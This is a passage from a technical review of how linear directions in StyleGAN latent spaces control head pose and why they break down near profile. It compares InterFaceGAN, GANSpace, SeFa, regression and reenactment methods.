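# Linear latent directions for head pose in GANs and their limited angular range

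## Head orientation and the latent spaces of face generators

A face generator is a neural network that converts a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a person who does not exist. In StyleGAN, a family of generators introduced by Nvidia researchers in 2018, adding a fixed vector to the code turns the head left or right while leaving most of the picture unchanged. Another vector tilts the head up or down. These vectors are called pose directions, and changing a picture by moving its code is called steering. Pose directions work well on faces that look roughly towards the camera, but they fail as the head nears profile. The head stops turning, the face becomes a different person's, or the image becomes badly distorted.

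### Yaw, pitch and roll

Three angles describe head pose, the orientation of the head relative to the camera. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis, as in shaking one's head. Pitch is rotation about the axis that runs from ear to ear, as in nodding. Roll is rotation about the axis perpendicular to both, as in leaning the head towards a shoulder. *Mathematical Foundation and Corrections for Full-Range Head Pose Estimation* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets all three to zero for a straight frontal face and lets each run from −180° to 180°. Many papers on head pose don't state the order of the rotations, but this one notes that the three angles fix an orientation only if the order is known, since turning and then nodding gives a different result from nodding and then turning.

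Yaw is periodic. A head that keeps turning passes profile at 90°, faces directly away at 180°, and returns through the other profile to where it started, so 180° and −180° are the same view. Portraits cover only a short arc of this circle. In CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, just 4.48% of the pictures have a yaw beyond 40° to either side, according to *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023). Work on generators often defines pose angles over a limited range. *Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025), a study of pose control in StyleGAN2, restricts every angle to between −90° and 90°.

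### From random numbers to a face

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN: two neural networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ takes a random latent code $z$ and outputs an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph. Training, as De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, set it out, looks for

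$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ is a photograph from the training set. Updates to $D$ raise this sum, and updates to $G$ lower it by producing images that $D$ rates as real. In the ideal end state the generated images follow the same distribution as the photographs, and $D$ outputs 0.5 for all of them. Nothing in the formula mentions yaw. Whatever orderly relation exists between code and angle is a by-product of imitating photographs, and training works against views that the photographs lack, because the discriminator can recognise them as fake.

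In older GANs, the code enters only at the first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) changed this design. Its code $z$ consists of 512 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the space of these codes is called Z. An eight-layer mapping network converts $z$ into another vector of 512 numbers, $w$, in a space called W. The synthesis network, which draws the image, starts from a constant that is the same for every face. All differences between faces therefore come from $w$, except for details such as the placement of single hairs, which added noise determines.

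At every layer, a learned linear map with an offset turns $w$ into a scale and a shift for each feature map, which is a grid of intermediate values. The layer normalises each feature map to mean zero and variance one, then multiplies by the scale and adds the shift. A generator for images of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 18 such layers, two for each resolution from 4 by 4 upwards. When Karras and colleagues copied the settings of the four coarsest layers from one face to another, pose carried over, along with face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses, while the second face kept its colours and finer features. According to He and colleagues, the reason is geometric. In a StyleGAN2 model for 256-pixel images, one value entering an early layer influences a patch of 251 by 251 pixels, nearly the whole picture, whereas one entering a late layer influences a patch of 11 by 11. Turning a head moves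 everything at once, so only the early layers can do it coherently.

The second space, W, is useful because it can reduce a distortion in Z. Codes in Z must follow a fixed Gaussian distribution, and each kind of face must be as frequent in Z as in the training set. If the photographs include long-haired women and short-haired men but no long-haired men, the relation between code and appearance has to curve so that no part of Z corresponds to long-haired men. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo some of this curvature. Karras and colleagues argue that training should favour this, because realistic images should be easier to generate from a straighter representation.

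Two measurements support the original case for a straight W. The first is how much the image changes perceptually over tiny steps between random codes, which increases when the path is crooked. It was 412 for a traditional generator in Z and 234 for the full style-based generator in W. The second is a score for how well a flat plane through the space separates faces with an attribute from faces without it. This score, also better when lower, fell from 10.78 to 3.79. But the second test used the 40 yes-or-no attributes of CelebA, such as hair colour, beards, hats and smiles, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) list in full in *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation*. Head pose is not among them. The measurements therefore provide little direct evidence about yaw, and none about how far a straight line could follow it.

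W+ extends W by letting each of the 18 layers have its own $w$ instead of sharing one, so a point in W+ has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers rather than 512.

The average of all $w$ vectors, $\bar{w}$, gives a sort of average face. Generators tend to do badly on codes far from it, where training examples were rare, and truncation pulls such codes inwards:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

With $\psi$ below 1, image quality rises and variety falls. Truncation can also affect pose. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an influential study of directions in the latent spaces of face generators, applied $\psi = 0.7$ to the first eight layers in all its StyleGAN experiments, including the layers that control pose. Karras and colleagues also tried negative values of $\psi$, which move a code past the average to the opposite side. This produces an "anti-face", in which viewpoint, age, glasses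 and often gender flip. Even this crude straight line therefore runs from heads facing one way to heads facing the other.

All of this concerns invented people. To turn the head in an actual photograph $x$, one first needs a code that reproduces it, and the search for that code is inversion:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \ell(G(z), x)$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two images. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, sort the methods into optimisation, which adjusts the code step by step for one photograph and is accurate but slow; encoders, networks that output a code in one pass but may lose the person's identity; and hybrids, which refine an encoder's first guess. The choice of space matters as much as the method. Photographs do not fit into W without visible artefacts, as *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) reports from earlier work. W+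 reproduces them better, but *Delving StyleGAN Inversion for Image Editing* (2022) notes that its codes respond less flexibly to editing. When a photograph breaks up during a turn, the pose direction may be at fault, or the inverted code may have been a poor starting point. Experiments on generated faces avoid this ambiguity.

### The training photographs

Most face generators in this literature were trained on CelebA-HQ or Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ). CelebA-HQ contains 30,000 of the 202,599 images in CelebA, cleaned and enlarged to 1024 by 1024 pixels. FFHQ, which Karras and colleagues assembled for StyleGAN, contains 70,000 images from Flickr, with more variety in age, ethnicity and background.

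Both collections are aligned. Software locates landmarks on each face, such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these points land in standard positions. Levelling the eyes removes most of the roll but leaves yaw and pitch, because rotating a flat picture cannot turn a face towards the camera. The pose directions in this literature therefore mainly concern yaw and pitch. Karras and colleagues also added a mirror image of each photograph during training, so their training data contained as many heads facing left as right.

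### Reading an angle off an image

Measuring how far a pose direction turns a head requires a pose estimator, a program that estimates the head's angles from an image. Older estimators find facial landmarks and calculate which rotation of a standard three-dimensional head would put the landmarks in those positions. Shen and colleagues used a simpler method, computing yaw from five landmarks and recording only whether the head was turned left or right.

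Newer estimators skip the landmarks. Zhou and Gregson (2020), in *WHENet*, divide the circle of yaw into 120 bins of 3° each. Their network gives every bin a probability $p_i$, and the estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\theta = 3\sum_{i=1}^{120} p_i\left(i - \tfrac{121}{2}\right)$$

Because angles wrap around at 180°, ordinary squared error can greatly overstate a pose estimator's mistakes. For a head at 179°, an estimate of −179° is wrong by 2°, but squared error treats it as wrong by 358°. Networks trained with squared error behaved erratically beyond 150°, so Zhou and Gregson trained WHENet using the smaller angular difference instead. WHENet's average error across yaw, pitch and roll was 4.6° on two standard test sets, whose views run from frontal to roughly profile, and 7.7° on different images that covered the full range.

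Head pose is harder to estimate near profile. One eye and one corner of the mouth disappear, which hurts any method that needs landmarks. Labelled profile photographs are scarce, so estimators learn largely from synthetic ones. The common training set 300W-LP, for example, expands about 4,000 photographs into 122,450 images by rotating the faces artificially. The angles also become ambiguous, a problem known as gimbal lock. *Face Alignment in Full Pose Range* (2018) gives the example of a head that pitches by 20° and then yaws by 90°, which ends up in the same position as one that yaws by 90° and then rolls by 20°.

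The ambiguity can give an accurate estimate a large measured error. Cao, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *A Vector-based Representation to Enhance Head Pose Estimation*, compare two nearly identical profile images from 300W-LP. An estimator that gave one image the other's label would have an average error of about 44° over the three angles, although the actual head directions differ by about 2°. Almost all of that error is in pitch and roll, since the two yaw labels differ by only 1.5°.

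*DirectMHP* (2023) reports that another full-range estimator's yaw error stays about level around the whole circle, while its pitch and roll errors become extreme near 90°. When a latent pose direction turns a head toward profile, the measured yaw therefore deserves more trust than any measured change in pitch or roll. The yaw reading still deserves some caution, because the DirectMHP figures cover only the 6,715 of 7,505 heads that the program detected, and the missed heads included extreme views. Generated faces that have begun to break up also differ from the images used to train estimators.

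### StyleGAN in 2026

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps, have overtaken StyleGAN in image quality. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) compares generators on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, by a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). StyleGAN-XL, a large version of StyleGAN, scores 2.30. The best diffusion model in the comparison scores 1.13 with 250 steps, and the paper's own GAN scores 1.56 in a single pass.

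GANs are still improving, but some newer ones have dropped the latent space W, which made StyleGAN easy to steer. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler design with no mapping network and therefore no W. It beats StyleGAN2 on FFHQ at 256 pixels, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78 (lower is better).

Researchers who study latent directions have a good reason to keep using GANs. Diffusion models produce better images, but their latent directions correspond less closely to meaningful attributes, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *LatentGandr*. Changing the generator also doesn't settle questions about directions, since *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) notes that diffusion-based face editors still rely on predefined semantic directions.

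### How far one direction reaches

The simplest form of steering replaces a code $z$ with $z + \alpha n$, where $n$ is the pose direction and $\alpha$ sets the distance moved. Shen and colleagues found that this turns the head continuously, even though their method used only the labels "left" and "right". They also described a "distance effect", illustrated with gender, in which moving a code too far produces a face that no longer looks like the same person. For pose, they noticed that long moves through Z also changed the skin colour, and that W was less affected.

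Adding a single vector to the latent code turns the head smoothly for some tens of degrees, after which the turning stalls or the image becomes distorted. There are three main possible explanations, each with different testable consequences. If generators were trained on too few profile faces, adding more should extend the range. If the latent codes for a turning head lie along a curve, a curved path should extend the range in the same generator without new data. If the limit arises because yaw is an angle, no straight path will turn the head full circle, whatever the training data, and the same limit should apply to other periodic variables, such as the hour of the day.

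## How a pose direction is found

StyleGAN's training does not assign yaw to any one of the 512 numbers in $w$. Turning a head generally means changing many of them at once, so researchers have to estimate the direction. Small errors in the estimate matter because they grow with the distance moved. If a pose direction also points slightly towards old age, moving twice as far along it moves the code twice as far towards old age.

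### A boundary between left and right

InterFaceGAN treats yaw as a question with two answers. Shen and colleagues assume that a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface, divides the latent space into codes of left-facing heads and codes of right-facing heads. Let $n$ be the vector of length 1 at right angles to this pose boundary. The signed distance from the boundary to a code $z$ is then

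$$d(n, z) = n^\top z$$

which is positive for heads facing right and negative for heads facing left. The method also assumes that the pose score $f$ of the finished image is proportional to this distance:

$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\, n^\top z$$

Since $n^\top n = 1$, replacing $z$ with $z + \alpha n$ raises the score by $\lambda\alpha$ for any starting face. Proportionality is a much stronger assumption than the existence of a boundary, which only requires heads to face opposite ways on its two sides. Under proportionality, equal steps must have equal effects on every face, however far the head has already turned.

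Shen and colleagues applied the same procedure to smiling, age, gender and eyeglasses. For pose it runs as follows:

1. Train a network on CelebA to locate five facial landmarks, and compute yaw from their positions.
2. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes and score each one.
3. Sort the faces by score, and keep the 10,000 highest and the 10,000 lowest.
4. Train a linear support vector machine on 70% of these, with the codes as inputs and "left" or "right" as labels. This kind of classifier finds the hyperplane that separates two groups by the widest margin.
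5. Take the vector at right angles to the hyperplane and scale it to length 1.

The third step keeps only clear cases, because the scoring network makes mistakes on ambiguous ones. For yaw, the clear cases are presumably the 2% of heads turned furthest to each side.

The remaining 30% of the selected faces, 6,000 in total, serve as a test set. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the InterFaceGAN study, reports that the pose boundary in W put 100.0% of the test faces on the correct side. It also correctly placed 93.1% of the 480,000 faces outside the selection, not counting those whose scores were too close to the middle to trust. In Z, the figures were 98.0% and 73.3%. On the larger set, pose had the highest accuracy of the five attributes in both spaces. Gender was second in W, at 86.1%.

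StyleGAN's pose boundary is much less accurate in Z than in W, probably because the mapping network straightens out a relation that is curved in Z, as Karras and colleagues predicted. Shen and colleagues suggest that the scoring network mislabels ambiguous faces, but this can't account for most of the gap, because the labels for W came from the same network. A Gaussian input space can still have a fairly flat pose boundary. Progressive GAN, Nvidia's predecessor to StyleGAN, has no W, and its boundary in Z reached 90.3% accuracy on the larger set. Shen and colleagues offer two possible reasons why Progressive GAN did better in Z. The generators were trained on different photographs (CelebA-HQ for Progressive GAN, FFHQ for StyleGAN), and StyleGAN's training may favour an orderly W over an orderly Z.

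These accuracies measure only how often a boundary correctly classifies which side a head faces. A boundary could score 100% without distinguishing a yaw of 20° from one of 40°. However, *LARGE* (2021) reports that a linear mapping can convert distances from such boundaries into angles fairly well.

Because Z is Gaussian, the standard deviation is a natural unit for $\alpha$. For a random code, $n^\top z$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. An edit can easily move a code further than that, into a region from which the generator almost never received codes in training, and the distance effect appears there.

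### Keeping other attributes fixed

If moving along one direction also changes a second attribute, a projection can remove the overlap. Given directions $n_1$ and $n_2$, both of length 1, the corrected direction is

$$n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\, n_2$$

The projected direction is orthogonal to $n_2$, so moving along it does not change the distance from the second attribute's boundary. To hold several attributes fixed, one subtracts the original direction's projection onto the space spanned by their directions. Shen and colleagues call this conditional manipulation.

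Projecting out the other four attribute directions barely changes the pose direction. In StyleGAN's Z space, pose overlapped most with eyeglasses, with a cosine of 0.08 in absolute value, and removing that overlap rotates the pose direction by less than 5°. Age and eyeglasses had a cosine of 0.72, so the same correction rotates either direction by about 46°. In W space, all the directions were already nearly perpendicular, and no cosine involving pose exceeded 0.03 in absolute value, so the projection has almost no effect.

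Moving along one direction can change another attribute even when the two attributes' directions are nearly perpendicular. The age and eyeglasses directions in W had a cosine of 0.05, yet moving along the age direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20. On 2,000 generated faces, moving along the pose direction in W raised the pose score by 0.51 but changed each of the other four scores by at most 0.06.

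Yaw's independence probably comes partly from the mirrored photographs in StyleGAN's training. For each old man facing left, the training set also contains the same man facing right, so the side a head faces cannot correlate with age, gender or eyeglasses. Mirroring does not remove correlations with pitch, because it leaves a face's upward or downward tilt unchanged. It also does not remove correlations with how far a head is turned, so if one group of people tends to pose more frontally than another, a generator can reproduce that link.

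### The layers that carry pose

In W+, one can add $\alpha n$ at some layers and leave the others alone. Shen and colleagues divided the 18 layers into five groups and measured how much each attribute's score rose when they applied its direction to one group at a time:

| Layers edited | Pose | Smile | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0–17) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0–1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
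| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4–5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6–7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two layers produce most of the turn, and layers after the third contribute little. This agrees with He and colleagues' calculation that only the early layers influence the whole picture at once. *StyleAlign* (2021) likewise uses only the first four layers to estimate yaw from latent codes. The pose effects of the separate groups add up to 0.66, more than the 0.51 from editing every layer, so the layers' effects on the score are not additive.

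InterFaceGAN's figures give limited support for the idea that restricting an edit to the early layers turns the head without altering the person. Shen and colleagues used a face recognition network to measure the distance between faces before and after editing, where a larger distance means less similar faces. The distance was 0.46 when they edited all layers and 0.39 when they edited only layers 0 and 1. This identity change fell by 15%, but the pose change fell by 18%, so the smaller turn could account for the whole reduction. Part of the distance may also come from the turn itself, since recognition networks have trouble with large poses.

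### Principal components of W

InterFaceGAN needs a network that scores pose. GANSpace does without one by starting from the spread of the codes. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, draw many random codes $z$, pass them through the mapping network, and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the resulting $w$ vectors. PCA finds the axis along which a cloud of points spreads most, then the axis of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. If the columns of $V$ are these axes, an edit has the form

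$$w' = w + Vx$$

where each entry of $x$ works like a slider that starts at zero. A person moves the sliders, looks at the pictures and names the useful ones.

For a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, the first component changes apparent gender, and the second mixes head rotation with gender. Härkönen and colleagues applied the second component only to layers 0 to 2, which gave a fairly pure head rotation with less change in gender and identity. They judged this by eye, and the recognition distances from InterFaceGAN concern a direction that was cleaner to begin with, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

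PCA components can mix attributes because PCA ranks axes by spread alone. When two attributes spread the codes about equally widely, the axes that PCA returns can lie anywhere between them. It is more surprising that pose stands out at all. Across the models Härkönen and colleagues studied, large changes of viewpoint and geometry occurred only in the first 20 or so components. In a cat generator, they held the first eight coordinates fixed and randomised the other 504. The cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat's appearance and the background changed. Randomising only the first eight did the reverse. Eight randomly chosen axes did not separate pose and camera angle from appearance and background.

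Some of the remaining entanglement comes from the photographs. One end of the GANSpace gender edit tends to produce a man in front of a microphone, and the other a more frontal portrait of a woman. How far the head turns is therefore linked to gender in this model, and mirroring the photographs cannot remove this kind of link.

### Directions in the generator's weights

SeFa, short for "semantic factorization", needs neither labels nor sampled codes. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, examine only the first step that a generator applies to its code, which is a linear map with an offset:

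$$y = Az + b$$

Moving the code by $\alpha n$ changes $y$ by $\alpha A n$, and this change is the same for every face. Shen and Zhou look for the directions that change $y$ most:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{n^\top n = 1} \lVert An \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint on length, gives

$$A^\top A\, n = \mu n$$

so the solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$. The one with the largest eigenvalue changes $y$ most, the next largest comes second, and so on. A singular value decomposition of $A$ yields the same vectors, and the calculation takes less than a second. In StyleGAN, $A$ is the map that turns $w$ into the scales and shifts of a layer. To find directions for a group of layers, Shen and Zhou stack the matrices of those layers on top of each other.

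*OptGAN* (2022) notes that SeFa is similar to GANSpace. SeFa is approximately PCA on the generator's weights, while GANSpace performs PCA on latent vectors. A person still has to look through the results and decide which direction is pose.

On Progressive GAN, SeFa's pose direction changed the pose score by 0.51, against 0.53 for InterFaceGAN's. Its largest side effect was a change of −0.11 in the gender score, compared with −0.09 in the age score for InterFaceGAN's. SeFa therefore found a direction almost as good without using any labels. Pose is easy to find because turning a head changes so much of the picture. SeFa did worse with eyeglasses. The direction that Shen and Zhou report for eyeglasses has exactly the same effects as the one for gender, raising the gender score by 0.55 but the eyeglasses score by only 0.09. They explain that glasses are too small a variation to meet SeFa's criterion.

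Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with GANSpace on StyleGAN. In their examples, SeFa's pose edits preserve identity and skin colour better. People who were asked which method had changed an attribute more adequately chose SeFa for 59% of 2,000 edits, a modest preference that isn't specific to pose.

The formula for $y$ implies that any straight edit in W changes the scales and shifts at each layer in exact proportion to $\alpha$, even when $\alpha$ is very large and regardless of how the direction was found. If yaw stops changing as $\alpha$ grows, the cause must lie in how the synthesis network turns those scales and shifts into an image.

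### Regression on measured angles

None of these methods uses the size of the angle. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Linear-Encoded Facial Semantics*, do, by fitting differences in yaw to differences in code. For any measurable property $y$ of a generated face, a small step in W changes $y$ by approximately the gradient times the step. In general the gradient varies from place to place. Zheng and colleagues assume that it is the same everywhere in W, which gives

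$$\Delta y \approx v^\top \Delta w$$

They generate $N$ pairs of faces, measure the difference in yaw within each pair, and solve for $v$ by least squares:

$$v = (\Delta W^\top \Delta W)^{-1} \Delta W^\top \Delta Y$$

Each row of $\Delta W$ is the difference between two codes, and each entry of $\Delta Y$ is the corresponding difference in yaw. The formula needs more pairs of codes than a code has entries. Replacing yaw with pitch gives a pitch direction. Computing the gradient at a single code is an alternative, but Zheng and colleagues found local gradients too sensitive to noise.

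The angles come from a network trained without labels, which splits each picture into viewpoint, lighting, depth and surface colour and learns by reassembling the picture from these parts. Profile faces caused the original training method to collapse into implausible shapes and textures on generated faces modelled on CASIA WebFace, a collection with more varied poses than FFHQ. Zheng and colleagues stabilised training by swapping the shape and surface colour of two faces in half of the training cases. Each face then had to be rebuildable from another face's shape, so the network could no longer reproduce a profile view by using an extreme face shape.

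Zheng and colleagues tested the directions on a generator trained on FFHQ, using a separate landmark program to measure angles. A code's position along the yaw direction had a correlation of 0.95 with measured yaw, and its position along the pitch direction had a correlation of 0.76 with measured pitch. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line accounts for about 89% of the variation in yaw but only 58% of the variation in pitch. One likely reason is that pitch varies less in portraits, so measurement errors have a larger effect. The two directions were well separated. Position along the yaw direction had a correlation of only 0.04 with pitch, and position along the pitch direction had a correlation of only 0.01 with yaw. They left out roll because the photographs were aligned.

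Their edit also differs slightly from InterFaceGAN's. With $v$ scaled to length 1, it is

$$w^{(s)} = w - (w^\top v)\,v + s\,\sigma v$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $w^\top v$ over random codes. The subtraction removes whatever turn the code already had, and the last term puts a new one in its place. So $s$ sets where the head should end up, whereas InterFaceGAN's $\alpha$ sets how far to move it. If the gradient really were constant, all faces with the same $s$ would have nearly the same yaw.

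Zheng and colleagues also retrained StyleGAN2 with a penalty that encourages the entries of $w$ to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. They wanted to separate attributes better, but the penalty also helps align the vector for predicting yaw with the vector for changing it. Least squares finds the weighted sum of entries that best predicts yaw, and $v$ holds the weights. For changing yaw, a natural choice is the change in code that typically accompanies a change in yaw. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the codes and $c$ lists the covariance of each entry with yaw, then $v$ is $\Sigma^{-1}c$, while the typical change is proportional to $c$. These vectors generally point in different directions, but they align when the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

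### A matrix trained through the generator

Bounareli, Argyriou and Tzimiropoulos (2022), in *Finding Directions in GAN's Latent Space for Neural Face Reenactment*, avoid the problem by training directions on the pictures they produce. Reenactment means giving one person's face the head pose and expression of another's. Their method assumes a linear relation,

$$\Delta w = A\,\Delta p$$

where $\Delta p$ is the desired change in 15 numbers: yaw, pitch, roll and 12 coefficients that describe expression. (This $A$ is unrelated to the weight matrix in SeFa.) Each column of $A$ is the direction for one of the 15. The shift applies to eight layers with 512 entries each, so $A$ has 4,096 rows, and the layers can move in different ways.

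One round of training starts with two random codes, a source $w_s$ and a target $w_t$. The generator draws both faces, and a pretrained network estimates their parameters $p_s$ and $p_t$ by fitting a three-dimensional face model. The generator then draws a third face from

$$w_r = w_s + A(p_t - p_s)$$

which should show the source person in the target's pose. No such picture exists to compare it with, but the face model can supply the correct three-dimensional shape by combining the source's identity with the target's expression and pose. The training objective penalises departures from that shape, along with changes in identity and in general appearance. Training adjusts only $A$. In half of the rounds, just one of the 15 numbers changes, which teaches the columns to act separately.

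Removing the penalties on identity and appearance lowered identity similarity from 0.52 to 0.42 on 5,000 pairs of generated faces, while the average pose error rose only from 2.4° to 2.5°. Many different matrices can evidently turn a head about equally well, and a method that checks only the angle does not favor those that keep the person the same.

Bounareli and colleagues first fine-tuned the standard FFHQ generator on VoxCeleb, a collection of interview videos. They did this partly because earlier reenactment methods had used VoxCeleb, so a fair comparison required a generator that produces similar pictures. The other reason was that VoxCeleb has more varied head poses and expressions than FFHQ. Generators trained on FFHQ do not reproduce changes in roll, so there would be no roll direction to find. The fine-tuning had no reenactment objective and only trained the generator to produce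 images like those in VoxCeleb.

For real video, Bounareli and colleagues trained on a mixture of random and inverted codes, then continued on pairs of frames showing the same person. When one person's face drove another's, the pose error was 1.2°, the lowest of the seven methods compared. This is good evidence that a linear map can control pose accurately over the range common in interviews, although some of the accuracy comes from a step that briefly adjusts the generator to each source face, rather than from $A$. At extreme poses the images still had visible artefacts, which the researchers attribute to inversion.

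### Pose vectors from video

Videos can supply pose vectors without measuring angles. *Style Generator Inversion for Image Enhancement and Animation* (2019) describes a simple method that inverts the frames of a video of one person and averages the resulting latent codes. If the head's movements cancel out over the video, the average represents the person's identity, and subtracting it from one frame's code leaves a vector for the pose in that frame. Adding this vector to another person's code should transfer the pose. But the vector also contains everything else that differs between the frame and the average, including expression.

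Jahoda and Cech (2025), in *Pose and Facial Expression Transfer by using StyleGAN*, used a refined version as their baseline. They inverted every frame together with its mirror image, so that the average code showed a frontal face. The edited code for person B is

$$z_B + \alpha(z_{A_1} - z_{A_0})$$

with $z_{A_1}$ the code of a frame of person A, $z_{A_0}$ the frontal average for A, $z_B$ the frontal average for B, and $\alpha = 1$. In their examples, the baseline often failed to preserve B's identity and left artefacts.

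Their own method replaces the subtraction with two encoders. One encoder, $E_m$, extracts pose and expression from a source picture $s$, and the other, $E_i$, extracts identity from a target picture $t$. A mapping $M$ combines the two results into a code in W+, and an unmodified StyleGAN2 draws the face:

$$g = G\big(M(E_m(s) \oplus E_i(t))\big)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means the two lists of numbers are joined end to end. Training used just under 300,000 frames of about 6,000 people from VoxCeleb2, a larger successor to VoxCeleb. The frames had no labels for pose or expression.

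Jahoda and Cech's method still changes pose by adding a vector, although they describe most earlier StyleGAN editing as linear and non-linear editing as relatively unexplored. $M$ is a single linear layer, so its output is the sum of a term for pose and expression and a term for identity, plus perhaps a constant. Unlike in earlier linear editing, the vectors for different angles need not be multiples of one another, because the encoder can give each source picture its own. These vectors could trace a curve as a head turns. It is unclear from the experiment whether this helps near profile, because Jahoda and Cech removed extreme poses from the training data on the grounds that StyleGAN would struggle to generate them.

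### Assumptions, labels and angles

The methods demand very different amounts of information about pose:

| Method | Main assumption | Information about pose | Separate yaw and pitch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN (Shen and colleagues) | A flat boundary divides left from right | Left or right, from landmarks | Yaw only |
| GANSpace (Härkönen and colleagues) | Pose causes much of the spread in W | None, but a person names the directions | Not guaranteed |
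| SeFa (Shen and Zhou) | Pose directions strongly affect the first linear step | None, but a person names the directions | Not guaranteed |
| Least squares (Zheng and colleagues) | The gradient of the angle is constant in W | Angles from a network trained without labels | Yes |
| Trained matrix (Bounareli and colleagues) | A given change in pose needs the same shift for every face | Angles and expression from a pretrained face model | Yes, and roll |
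| Two encoders (Jahoda and Cech) | Pose and identity contribute separate terms to the code | Video clips without labels | No, and expression comes too |

SeFa and InterFaceGAN produced nearly the same pose change, so the choice of method matters less than it appears from the table for someone who only wants to turn generated faces a little. It matters more when a task requires a specific angle, because InterFaceGAN would need a second set of labels to control pitch, and GANSpace and SeFa provide no scale in degrees for yaw or pitch.

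The training photographs are mostly frontal, which limits all six methods. GANSpace and least squares derive their directions from random codes. Most of these codes produce nearly frontal heads, so the directions fit the middle of the pose range best. InterFaceGAN uses the two ends of the range, but these are only the most turned heads among 500,000 that the generator itself produced. SeFa does not sample, but it analyses weights learned from the same photographs.

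## How nearly linear yaw is near the frontal view

Near the frontal view, a linear fit predicts yaw from a latent code to within about 3° on average. This only partly supports the assumption behind pose directions, because "pose is linear" can mean several things, and a generator can be linear in one sense but not in another.

### Five meanings of "linear"

Let $\theta(w)$ be the yaw of the face that a generator draws from the code $w$, and let $n$ be a pose direction of length 1. The claim that pose is linear can then mean any of the following:

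- Flat boundary: a hyperplane separates the codes of left-facing heads from those of right-facing heads.
- Linear readout: a weighted sum of the entries of $w$, plus a constant, equals $\theta(w)$.
- Shared direction: adding $n$ turns every head the same way, whatever the face.
- Equal steps: on any one face, moving twice as far along $n$ turns the head twice as far.
- Isolation: moving along $n$ changes nothing except yaw.

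Four invented generators show how a generator can have some of these properties without the others. Each has a code of two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and steering means increasing $u$. In all but the last, the person's age depends only on $v$.

| Yaw in degrees | Flat boundary | Linear readout | Shared direction | Equal steps | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60u/(1+\lvert u\rvert)$ | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
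| $10(u - v^2)$ | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $10uv$ | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| $10u$, with age depending on $u+v$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If yaw is $60u/(1+\lvert u\rvert)$, the sign of $u$ always gives the side a head faces, so a classifier would score 100%. But the step from $u=0$ to $u=1$ turns the head by 30°, and the next step turns it by only 10°. If yaw is $10(u-v^2)$, steering is perfect because each step in $u$ turns every head by 10° and doesn't change age. But the left-facing and right-facing codes meet along a parabola, so no straight boundary separates them. If yaw is $10uv$, each head turns at a steady rate as $u$ increases, to the right if $v$ is positive and to the left if $v$ is negative.

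Whether yaw changes alone depends on the chosen direction as well as on the generator. In the last example, raising $u$ also makes the person older, but raising $u$ while lowering $v$ by the same amount turns the head without changing the person's age.

If a linear function predicted yaw correctly for every possible latent code, the boundary between left-facing and right-facing codes would be flat, the same direction would change yaw for every face, and equal steps along it would change yaw by equal amounts. But experiments can test such a function only on some codes, usually those of ordinary faces. A good fit on those codes doesn't show whether the function still holds when steering moves a code away from them.

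The accuracy of InterFaceGAN's pose boundary is evidence that the boundary is flat, and the small side effects of its edits are evidence that yaw is approximately isolated from other attributes. Lighting is one exception. Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between yaw and a code's position along their direction for sideways lighting. They suggest that viewpoint and lighting tend to be correlated in real photographs. Mirroring the training photographs cannot remove such a correlation, because a mirror image reverses the head and the light together.

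### Reading yaw from a distance

The most direct evidence for a linear readout comes from *LARGE*, which uses a generator to estimate attributes of real photographs from very few labels. For yaw, the method takes its pose direction from InterFaceGAN. An encoder called e4e inverts each photograph into W+. Because most layers have little to do with pose, the method takes a weighted sum of the layers' distances from the pose boundary:

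$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{18} S_i\,(n^\top w_i + b)$$

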